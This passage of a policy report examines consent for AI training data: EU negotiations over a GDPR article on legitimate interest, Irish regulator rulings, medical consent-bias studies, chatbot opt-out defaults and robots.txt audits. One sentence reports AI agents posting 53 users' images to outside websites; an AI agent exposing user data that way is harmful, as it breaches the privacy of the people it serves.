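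Some governments objected more strongly to the proposed article. In March, Latvia argued that special rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the article from its compromise text of 15 April, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the decision as final. In June, Denmark complained that it was now difficult to see any real simplification for AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026).

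The article's "definitive" removal lasted about five months. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft had restored the article as Article 88bis. ETUCE, the teachers' union federation, protested in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its protections on minimisation, transparency and objection. The presidency then added a reference to the right to object, which several countries had pressed for (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). On 21 October the Council adopted its negotiating position, document ST 14756/2026, which includes Article 88bis.

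*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the adopted wording. Under that wording, companies may rely on legitimate interest, without asking for consent, to process personal data when developing and operating an AI system or model. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that lawful basis. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to AI processing on any lawful basis.

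A companion exception covers special categories of personal data. Such data may be in a training corpus only incidentally, and a company that finds it must delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an earlier draft from February, aimed this fallback at memorised data that the developer could remove only by re-engineering the model. In such cases, the law would accept a filter in place of removal.

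The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the article would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, which would let companies use decades of chats and social media posts, including data about people who were never their customers. noyb adds that the references to existing duties and to Article 21 change nothing, since those rules would apply anyway.

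"Automatically" is an overstatement, because an article that invokes legitimate interest still requires the three-part test, and a company that failed the balancing part would break the law. noyb's point about the safeguards is stronger. The February draft counted an unconditional right to object among the measures that help a company pass the test, whereas Article 21 lets the company contest an objection. If Cornelißen's reading is right, the Council's wording does add protection, because the right to object would also apply under lawful bases that Article 21 doesn't cover now, such as contract. That would matter to some customers of AI companies but hardly at all to people whose data comes from a web crawl.

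The main argument for the article is that it would provide legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank report with support or input from Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others, argues that doubt about the lawful basis has held back European AI development. It argues that the article would confirm that large-scale training doesn't always need consent. The report also criticises the Commission's wording, including the vague phrase "where appropriate", the undefined "operation" of AI, and the room it leaves for member states to reintroduce a consent requirement.

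The gain in certainty looks modest, though. Companies already rely on legitimate interest, and under the article they would still have to meet the balancing test, which depends on the facts of each case. The article's effect would depend on how regulators and judges read it. They could take it as confirmation that developers may attempt the test, which would change little, or as a hint that developers should usually pass. ETUCE fears the second reading, a legal presumption that AI training has great value to society. This is a better objection than the claim that all training becomes lawful.

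Critics and supporters also disagree about who would benefit. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data. CERRE partly agrees, warning that several measures in the package could strengthen large incumbents, which can absorb the cost of repeated legal assessments more easily than small firms. Aura Salla, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

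Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, which may be why noyb still lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article.

Parliament has yet to take a position. Salla's co-negotiator, Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection. In early October, she and Salla were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and talks with the Council can start only after that. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the existing GDPR applies.

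### The Irish regulator and private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles much of the enforcement because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how it supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Besides conducting formal inquiries, the regulator runs a voluntary process in which companies present their plans and it presses for changes before launch.

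LinkedIn told the regulator in March 2025 that it intended to train its own generative models on its European members' data. LexisNexis (2025) reports that LinkedIn then narrowed its plan, explained it more clearly, and added an opt-out and safeguards for minors. The regulator said that it had not approved the training and would keep monitoring it.

The Data Protection Commission took a stricter position on 4 December 2026 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, which concerns agents that users connect to their email or direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that these tools extracted from private messages. The regulator told them that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and the companies committed not to do it. Several also promised not to train on special category data, though talks on that point continue.

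The regulator was especially concerned about people who correspond with an agent's user. If a woman connects an agent to her inbox, the agent can read every email her brother has sent her. He probably doesn't know the agent exists, so he can't object to it. An opt-out in her settings would have left the decision about his messages to her.

The statement names no companies and records commitments rather than a formal decision. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps its promise, since private messages leave no public trace that could later appear in a list of sources. The Data Protection Commission says it will take further action where necessary and reminds people of their right to opt out of other training.

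### Whether a right to object amounts to consent

A right to object is an opt-out, so it treats people who do nothing as if they had agreed. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000 members, 50 would object to training, 100 would agree if asked, and 850 would never respond. If every objection succeeds, the developer can use data from 950 people under a right to object, but from only 100 if it needs consent. The larger corpus represents the members better, but the developer still doesn't know whether the 850 want their data used.

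An unconditional opt-out, which companies can offer voluntarily, comes closer to consent than Article 21 does.

| | Consent | Right to object under Article 21 | Unconditional opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What silence means | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reason the person must give | None | Grounds from their own situation | None |
| Can the company refuse? | No | Yes, on compelling grounds | No |
| Must the company first balance interests? | No | Yes | Yes, if it relies on legitimate interest |

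The last row contains the best argument for legitimate interest, which is that a properly conducted balancing test could protect people who ignore notices better than a consent box. If a person clicks "agree" without reading, the company doesn't have to do the test. Under legitimate interest, the company has to consider the brother's situation even if he never hears of it, and it may have to leave his thread out.

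But the company applies the balancing test to its own product. In *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (Newman, 2026), an Irish commissioner confirms that the regulator can review whether model providers apply the test correctly. Such a review can correct a bad assessment, but it doesn't give people a choice about whether their data is used.

How much choice the right to object gives a person depends on their relationship with the company. A LinkedIn member who gets a notice before training starts and can refuse with one click has a real opportunity to say no. The brother gets no notice, and a company that has scraped the forum may not learn that he objects until it has trained the model.

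## Research consent and studies of who agrees

A university or hospital usually knows whose data it wants, so unlike a web crawler, it can ask people first. Medical researchers have asked for consent for decades, under ethics rules that most AI developers don't have to follow. Some have counted who agrees, and their counts are the best evidence so far on how a consent requirement changes the data that remain.

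### What a participant agrees to

Specific consent covers one described study. The sister on the carers' forum gave it when she let a university team analyse her posts. If the team later wanted to train a chatbot on them, it would have to ask her again and describe the chatbot, which is difficult if the chatbot is meant to answer any question from anybody. A developer bound by specific consent would also have to ask again before training its next model.

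Broad consent covers a range of future studies within stated limits. The GDPR allows a version of this, in which people agree to an area of research when scientists can't yet say exactly what they will do. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, on health databases and stores of tissue samples, treats such consent as valid only if people learn beforehand about the risks, who will have access, and any commercial use. The declaration also requires an ethics committee to approve the database. A developer could ask for consent to "research on language models", but would need outside supervision of later uses, and a commercial product might fall outside the description.

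People know less about what they are accepting when its description is more open-ended. Tom, Keane and colleagues (2020) argue in *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology* that consent to future uses is not truly informed if nobody has told the patient what those uses are.

Dynamic consent replaces the single signature with an online account, where researchers message participants about each new project and participants accept or refuse it. To offer this, an AI developer would have to keep a record linking every person to their data, which conflicts with removing names for privacy. The developer would also have to decide what to do about people who never open the messages.

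Participants can withdraw under any of these arrangements, but withdrawal normally affects only later use. The Declaration of Taipei sets this limit for databases, and under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A developer that followed research practice would exclude the person's data from its next training run but might not change the models it had already trained.

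### When researchers don't have to ask

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, calls for consent to the storage and reuse of identifiable data. If getting consent is impracticable, researchers may go ahead only with an ethics committee's approval.

The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people in the United States, lets an ethics board waive consent only if it finds that the research carries no more than minimal risk, that researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver, and that the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers who want data with names attached must also show that they couldn't practicably do the research without the names. The board can waive consent for people who have said nothing, but not for anyone who has refused a request for broad consent.

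A developer that put a web crawl through this test could easily show that it couldn't ask everyone for consent. It would have more trouble showing that the risk was minimal, because models can memorise training data, and that it needed to use people's names.

The test does not apply to much research, because the Common Rule exempts the reuse of information that is publicly available or that researchers record without revealing who the people are. A study of an open forum could be exempt because the posts are public, and the brother would have no say in it. The rule generally does not cover a company that trains a model with its own money.

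Eye research offers an example of careful data reuse without individual consent. According to Tom and colleagues, ethics authorities in many countries don't require individual consent for retrospective studies of de-identified records, and most clinical research on eyes works this way. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the AI company DeepMind used de-identified scans to develop a tool for deciding which patients with retinal disease need treatment most urgently. Their contract prohibited attempts to identify anyone or to link the scans with other datasets. The partners consulted patient charities early on, and patients could opt out locally or nationally. Tom's co-author Keane led the collaboration, so this is an insider's account, but the safeguards are specific enough to compare with those of a web crawl. Unlike the operator of a web crawl, the hospital had a single purpose and a defined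 set of patients it could inform.

De-identification does not fully protect people's privacy. Software can estimate a person's age and sex from a photograph of the retina, and linking records with other datasets can reveal who someone is. A neighbour may still recognise the story in a forum post after the name is removed.

In the EU, the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected, and lets national laws permit research on health data without consent if researchers adopt safeguards. Countries have used this freedom differently, as de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues explain in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (2023). The Dutch code of conduct requires consent by default, but one of its exceptions applies when asking for consent would produce a low or selective response and researchers couldn't correct for the resulting consent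 bias.

An AI developer might want to use that argument, but it applies only if the research is in the public interest, patients have not objected, and researchers use safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A company training a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to meet the public interest condition.

### Consent by a community

Under all these rules, consent is one person's decision. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2019 CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) add a claim held by a people as a whole. A recording of one speaker of an Indigenous language helps a model learn a language that others share, so under CARE the speaker's consent alone isn't enough.

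A developer that followed the principles would have to find out who can speak for the community, agree terms before training, share the benefits, and accept a refusal. A community can also build the technology itself. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that community members gave, and it controls the use of those recordings under a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship.

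Collective consent can conflict with individual consent. A Māori writer may want her essays in a training corpus when the body that decides for the group has refused, and the CARE principles don't settle whose choice should prevail. A collective refusal also changes a corpus more abruptly than individual refusals do, because it removes all of the group's text.

### Who says yes to medical researchers

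De Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in which researchers asked to reuse medical records. Only one, an Australian trial, compared opt-in with opt-out directly. Its researchers wrote to mothers about linking their infants' vaccination records with hospital records to look for side effects. They randomly assigned 564 mothers to opt-in and 565 to opt-out. In the opt-in group, 120 mothers (21.3%) agreed. In the opt-out group, 25 refused, so the researchers could use the data of the other 540 (95.6%).

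Because each mother was randomly assigned a letter, the two results can be combined. About 21 in 100 mothers would actively agree, about 4 would actively refuse, and the other 74 or so would keep whichever default they were given. If a company reports that 95% of its users "allow" training, that figure might therefore reflect little more than the company's default setting.

Other opt-in studies had an average consent rate far above 21%. De Man and colleagues calculate an average of 84% across the 13 studies that used only an opt-in procedure, with a range from 18.6% to 99%. That average depends a lot on how researchers asked. Three large studies, which asked at a hospital's registration desk, in a clinic or at the end of a telephone interview, supplied 83% of the people. Opt-in requests by post averaged 56.5%. Reminders seem to have helped, though less than the review reports. It gives an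 average of 75.5% for postal studies with reminders, but the rate calculated from its own counts for those studies is 61%, compared with 53% without reminders.

A developer could probably get many more people to agree by asking at a moment when they have to answer. But a patient asked at a registration desk may feel that refusing would be awkward or would affect their care, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people chose freely.

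Only seven of the 15 studies used sound statistics to compare the people who agreed with those who did not. In the Australian opt-in group, mothers aged 40 or over were about four times as likely to agree as those aged 18 to 24. Mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. Neither difference appeared in the opt-out group.

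Consent bias can also change a medical finding. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, 13% of the patients who didn't consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who did. Survival estimates based only on the consenting patients would be too hopeful. (Some of the others may never have received a form, so not all of this gap reflects their choice.)

The direction of the bias varies too much between studies for a standard correction. Older mothers agreed more often in Australia, while older patients agreed less often in the New Zealand registry and in a British study of anaemia. In a Dutch study of an epilepsy drug, people with more illnesses were less likely to agree.

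The review concludes that opt-in produces more consent bias than opt-out, but it included only two opt-out procedures, and the Australian researchers didn't test whether the bias differed between their two groups. Arithmetic still supports the conclusion. If 4.4% of people refuse, a group that makes up half the population will make up at least 47.7% of the data, even if every refusal comes from that group. If only 21% agree, the same group could make up all of the data or none of it.

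### The letter from Geneva

In *REPRESENT*, a much larger study, Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) followed 44,819 adults who had stayed at Geneva University Hospitals. The hospital wrote to them afterwards to ask for broad consent to research on their past, present and future data. Of these adults, 10,299 signed, 2,761 refused, 28,676 never answered, and the rest did not receive the letter.

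Bosmani and colleagues compared the people who signed with those who never answered. Swiss citizens made up 52.4% of this combined group. Of the Swiss, 32.3% had signed, compared with 19.9% of everyone else. The earlier share formula turns these rates into the share of Swiss citizens in the data that the hospital may use:

(0.524 × 0.323) / (0.524 × 0.323 + 0.476 × 0.199) = 0.169 / (0.169 + 0.095) ≈ 0.64

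The actual figure was also 64%. Swiss patients were about 1.6 times as likely to sign, which raised their share from a narrow majority to nearly two thirds.

Language probably explains part of the gap. Among French speakers, 29.1% signed, compared with 20.9% of people whose language had a translated form and 15.4% of those whose language had none. The hospital at first sent the form in French, so some patients may have received a request they couldn't read. Illness also mattered. Nearly 40% of cancer patients signed, but only about 20% of patients with dementia, who may not have been able to decide.

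The comparison leaves out the 2,761 people who actively refused, because the hospital's data protection policy barred the researchers from using their records. The published rates are therefore slightly too high as a measure of everyone who received the letter. However, the missing refusals can't explain the shift in nationality. Swiss citizens made up about 56% of those who received the letter if every refuser was Swiss, and about 49% if none was, both well below 64%.

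The exclusion matters more for questions about opinions, because people who took the trouble to send back a refusal are the most likely to have strong views about privacy or medical research, and the study cannot describe them. Ten times as many people did not reply as refused. If the hospital had used an opt-out procedure and received the same refusals, it could have used the data of all 38,975 people in the comparison, and the Swiss share would have been 52.4%.

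### Conversations given for training

Post-training data can meet research consent standards more easily than web text, because developers can recruit people and tell them what they are contributing to. Developers did this in different ways for three well-known datasets.

Paid participants in PRISM, an academic dataset from 2024, gave informed consent and answered a survey about themselves before they talked to chatbots and rated the answers. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*). It records details such as each person's gender, ethnicity, age, religion, education and country of birth. The participants wrote mostly in English, and although they came from many countries, British and American residents were heavily represented.

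Kearney and colleagues used the PRISM data in a way that the participants might not have imagined. They placed each conversation before an unrelated question, such as one about a salary or a medical symptom, to test whether a model's answer depended on who seemed to be asking. A study like that needs both the conversations and the participants' personal details, and specific consent to one narrow project would not have allowed it.

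OpenAssistant relied on volunteers. More than 13,000 people wrote and rated messages for an open chatbot, knowing that the project would publish the results as training data. The contributors who answered a survey about themselves were about 89% male, with a median age of 26. This skew reflects who chose to answer an open internet call to build a chatbot in their spare time, since the project did not turn away women or older people.

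WildChat gave users free access to ChatGPT's underlying models if they agreed on screen that researchers could collect and publish their conversations. The researchers gathered about a million conversations this way. They could estimate users' countries from their IP addresses, but not their age, education or views, because they didn't survey them. People who already paid for ChatGPT had less reason to accept, so the dataset may underrepresent them.

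The case for consent is weaker for some popular training data. ShareGPT was a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations, and one dataset built from it contains 50,496 of them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* that users may not have expected their chats to appear on a public website. Automatic detection flagged personal details in roughly 30,000 of the conversations. When the researchers read a sample, they found that people had disclosed information about others as well as themselves. Developers have widely used the data to train other models, although sending a friend a link to a conversation is not the same as agreeing to have it published or used for training.

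### Chat training settings in late 2026

The largest source of conversations is the chatbots' own users, and companies mostly train on these conversations unless the user opts out. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among them, and adds that Meta's rules vary by country.

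OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that the training setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. In Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, training depends on a broader setting called Keep activity, which was on by default for adults and off for under-18s in the November 2024 version of Google's terms.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the use of chats for training as something the user chooses to allow. But BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, which covered the change when the company began collecting chats for training, describes it as an opt-out. Both descriptions would fit a switch that is already on when the user first sees it.

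| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the setting | Improve the model for everyone | Keep activity | Help improve our AI models |
| What the user loses by turning it off | Nothing; chat history stays | Saved history for new chats, some connected apps, tasks in a remote browser | The terms list no loss |
| Effect on earlier chats | None; it covers new conversations only | None; the user can delete them, but not copies that human reviewers have seen | Future training runs leave them out |
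| Training uses that continue | Chats on which the user gives feedback; sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work | Feedback, together with up to 24 hours of recent chats | Feedback; chats that safety filters flag, for use in safety models |

How a company treats earlier chats matters to someone who discovers the setting after a year of use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will stay out of training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* also excludes stored chats from future training runs, but not from training that has already begun or from finished models. This is close to withdrawal in medical research. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

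Opting out once may not cover everything a person does with the same company. OpenAI has separate controls for voice conversations and for the extra context that its coding tool Codex collects, and the main ChatGPT switch doesn't change the Codex setting. Clicking thumbs-down on one bad answer, which few people would think of as consent, can also let OpenAI train on the entire conversation, even after the user has opted out.

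The companies reverse the default for other customers and other kinds of data. OpenAI doesn't train on chats from business, university or healthcare workspaces unless the customer opts in. Google uses recordings of a user's voice only if the user turns that on. In Europe, it cites consent as its legal basis for using the recordings, but legitimate interest for improving its models with typed chats. If a user changes neither setting, Google can therefore use their typed chats but not their voice recordings.

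The opt-out default can expose people in ways that have little to do with what a model learns. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 users' images to outside websites, all from people who had not opted out of training (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

### How design affects refusal

Opting out takes about a minute on several of these services, by Begeek's estimate, but users have to know the setting exists. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023, and 14 had never heard of the training opt-out. Most liked the idea once they learned about it.

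At the time, users could opt out in two ways. A switch in the settings stopped training but also stopped ChatGPT from saving chat history. All but one participant found it, and several didn't want to use it because they would lose their history. A separate form let people refuse training and keep their history, but OpenAI had put the link in a help article, and none of the participants found it on their own.

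OpenAI has since separated training from chat history. Google still links the two, and a Gemini user who turns off Keep activity also can't connect the chatbot to Google Workspace, including their email and documents. Judging by the ChatGPT interviews, some Gemini users will leave the setting on to keep those features. Their chats will then count as permitted, although they would have refused if they could have done so without losing anything.

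Several participants also wanted to refuse consent for individual conversations. One often gave ChatGPT strange tests and thought those chats should be left out of training for the model's own good. Temporary chats, which the three companies now offer under various names, come close to allowing this choice, but the user has to select one before typing.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare chatbot users who refuse to let their data be used for training with those who don't. The companies don't publish refusal rates by country, language or age, or say whether the two groups want different things from a chatbot. Privacy surveys can't replace this information, because the Australian trial shows that people's silence is a poor indication of what they have decided.

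Six of Zhang's 19 interview participants had a fairly accurate idea of how a language model produces its answers, and all six had technical backgrounds. Four of the six already knew about the opt-out, compared with one of the other 13. If that pattern held among users in general, people who understand the technology would be overrepresented among those who refuse. But 19 people are far too few to establish the pattern, and people who know about the opt-out don't necessarily use it.

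The terms themselves also shift the mix of training data. OpenAI doesn't train on a nurse's chats in her hospital's ChatGPT workspace unless the hospital opts in, but it trains on a self-employed carer's free-plan chats by default. Chats about professional work in large organisations therefore probably make up a smaller share of the training data than of actual use.

Companies could publish refusal rates by country and plan without reading any conversations. Comparing the requests of users who consent and users who refuse would be harder, because it would mean analysing the chats of people who had refused to let the company learn from them. The Geneva researchers faced the same problem.

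### Why weighting can fail

Statisticians use weighting to correct a lopsided sample, and up-sampling the patients' posts in the earlier medicine example was a crude form of it. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In Geneva, each Swiss patient who signed would count as 0.524 / 0.64, or about 0.82 of a person, and each non-Swiss patient who signed as 0.476 / 0.36, or about 1.32. The weighted data would then be 52.4% Swiss, like the population. A developer can do the same with preference data by giving some people's ratings more influence in training.

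Like up-sampling, weighting can't correct for differences between the people in a group who agree and those who don't. An invented example shows how large the error can be. A chatbot has 1,000 users, 600 younger and 400 older. Half the users in each age group are wary, meaning they want the chatbot to decline questions about private individuals. Wary users are a third as likely as the others to permit training: 10% versus 30% among younger users, and 20% versus 60% among older users.

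| Users | Number | Agree to training | After weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, wary | 300 | 30 | 42 |
| Younger, not wary | 300 | 90 | 126 |
| Older, wary | 200 | 40 | 28 |
| Older, not wary | 200 | 120 | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 280 |

Younger people make up 60% of users but only 43% of those who agree. Weighting by age restores their share to 60%. Wary users make up half of all users but only a quarter of those who agree, and weighting leaves that share unchanged. The weighted data look representative by age, but the ratings run three to one against the wary users' view.

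The developer can't fix this by weighting on wariness, because it doesn't know how many of the missing users are wary. It knows that 70 users are wary and 210 are not, but the other 720 have told it nothing, so the true share of wary users could be anywhere from 7% to 79%.

If personal information predicted people's views, collecting more of it would help correct for users who refuse consent because they care about privacy. Researchers can weight PRISM by age, religion or education, but they can weight WildChat by country and little else. To get PRISM's level of detail, a chatbot company would have to ask millions of users about their religion and schooling, which might well lead more of them to refuse.

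A cheaper option is to ask a random sample of refusers a few questions about what they want from a chatbot, with separate consent and a promise not to train on their answers. That would narrow the range considerably, though some would refuse this request too.

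## Web audits of who refuses and whether crawlers obey

Anyone can download a website's robots.txt file, whereas chatbot companies don't publish their refusal rates. Researchers have used robots.txt files to count refusals across millions of sites, and some have run their own websites to see which crawlers obey.

### The 2024 audit

Longpre and colleagues carried out the first large audit. They drew two samples of domains from three open training corpora derived from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). The first sample combined the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 after merging the lists. The second was a random draw of 10,000 from the ten million domains that all three corpora share. They collected monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from a web archive, going back to January 2016. They counted a domain's text as restricted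 if its robots.txt completely banned the crawler of at least one major AI developer or web archive.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from such domains. By April 2024 the figure was 5% to 7%, and among the largest domains it was 20% to 33%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, which gave site owners specific names they could block. News sites changed most, with restrictions covering nearly 45% of news text among the largest domains, up from 3% a year earlier.

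Site owners refused some developers far more often than others. Among C4's largest domains, bans on OpenAI covered 25.9% of the text, bans on Anthropic 13.3% and bans on Meta 4.1%. Many owners may not have known what Meta's crawler was called, so the low figure doesn't show that they trusted Meta more. About 4.5% of sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own, but did not refuse ClaudeBot, its documented crawler.

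Terms of service that ruled out crawling or AI use covered about 45% of C4's text, with a margin of error of some 15 percentage points, while robots.txt bans covered 5%. A developer that filters by robots.txt alone will therefore keep most of the text whose owners have objected somewhere on their site. Some sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt, and others had a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. Terms can also draw distinctions that a list of crawler names can't, such as allowing academic use and refusing commercial use, but most crawlers ignore terms of service.

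Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt bans would cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of the text by April 2025. The main audits since then have counted sites instead of text, so they can't confirm the forecast.

### Newer counts

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million websites that Chrome users visit most, fetched in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% banned GPTBot completely. About 4% also banned Google's search crawler, so some of the owners who banned GPTBot probably object to crawlers in general. Zyte checked 11,100 popular landing pages in 2026 and found that 12.7% of the sites named at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule. Lawenda found much lower rates in an October 2026 crawl that included small sites as well as popular ones.

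| Audit | Date | Sites counted | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | 2,000 largest sources of text | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Random domains from the corpora | 3.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | 1,000 most visited | 25.2% (GPTBot only) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | 1 million most visited | 10.6% (GPTBot only) |
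| Zyte | 2026 | 11,100 popular pages | 12.7% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | German sites in Common Crawl | 0.70% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | Czech sites in Common Crawl | 3.82% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | Random Slovak domains | 4.30% |

The rows don't form a trend, because each audit counted different sites and defined refusal differently. Across the audits, though, popular sites refuse more often. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Large sites also supply a lot of text, so a small percentage of sites can account for a large percentage of a corpus.

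Common Crawl's records understate refusal because sites that block its crawler rarely appear in them. To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official registry. Of those that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of those Common Crawl had recorded. The Common Crawl list therefore missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. Longpre and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their corpora date from before many sites began blocking crawlers.

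A large publisher may refuse crawlers as a bargaining position. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for paid access, data from the network company Cloudflare show that GPTBot is the AI crawler sites most often refuse and also most often explicitly allow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers with licensing deals, including the Wall Street Journal, Bild and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers and refused its competitors'.

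### Reputable news and misinformation

If accurate sites refuse more often than inaccurate ones, obeying their refusals could make a corpus less reliable. To look for such a difference, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. The sites came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and political leaning. The reputable sites had high or very high ratings for factual reporting, and the misinformation sites had low or very low ones. The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world and looked for complete bans on any of 63 AI crawlers.

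Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have the file. Among all working sites, with or without the file, the shares were 57.8% and 6.7%. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

Archived copies show that this gap widened quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites refused an AI crawler. By January 2024 half of them did, and by May 2025 nearly 60%. Among the misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Reputable publishers also seem to respond to news about crawlers. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of them went from allowing that crawler partial access to banning it completely.

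Popularity could explain some of the gap, since reputable sites tend to have more visitors and popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often. But 10 of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular placed no limits on AI crawlers, though 14 sites are too few to settle the question. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern, in which 55.4% of outlets rated highly factual banned GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings, but they used the same reviewers' ratings.

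They also used a measure that ranks sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites that both groups shared, 18.5% banned GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites with a strongly partisan audience on either side. In September 2022, before the current AI crawlers appeared, roughly 3% of each kind of site banned Common Crawl's crawler.

Robots.txt files make misinformation sites look more open than they are, because a server can also block crawlers that its robots.txt doesn't disallow. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting home pages under the name ClaudeBot. They got no page from 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites that block crawlers this way rarely disallow them in robots.txt. A hosting or security company may be doing the blocking for them, though the researchers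 didn't check.

### What the gap could do to a corpus

The formula from the medicine example can turn these refusal rates into a change in a corpus. Suppose misinformation supplies 5% of the news text a developer has collected, and the developer removes every site that refuses GPTBot. In May 2025, 52.54% of the reputable sites and 4.80% of the misinformation sites refused it, so the permission rates were 47.46% and 95.20%:

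(0.05 × 0.952) / (0.05 × 0.952 + 0.95 × 0.4746) = 0.0476 / 0.4985 ≈ 0.095

Misinformation's share rises from 5% to about 9.5% because the developer has lost more than half of the reputable text but only a little of the misinformation.

This calculation is only an illustration. It treats a percentage of sites as the same percentage of tokens, although a national newspaper publishes far more than a local one. Copies of articles from sites that refuse crawlers also survive on other sites. Developers filter for quality, so they might discard much of the misinformation anyway, or buy licences for the news they have lost. The labels "reputable" and "misinformation" come from human reviewers who mostly cover English-language media.

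Server blocks add more uncertainty. In the same calculation for ClaudeBot, using robots.txt alone, misinformation's share rises from 5% to about 8%. With server blocks included, the share could be from 6% to 11%, depending on how many sites use both methods.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check a real corpus, FineWeb, because its publisher releases it openly. They compared a version from 2020 with one from 2025. The share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Refusals would be expected to shift the shares in these directions, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals were the cause, and much else about the web changed in those five years. The size of the partisan shift is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper they report far larger increases for the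 periods before and after 2023.

They also looked for a decline in educational quality but found none. The share of FineWeb that an automatic grader rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

### Which crawlers obey

Crawlers that collect training data mostly respect robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a six-month test in which nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' websites uninvited. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file, although it had obeyed it when the researchers prompted ChatGPT to visit.

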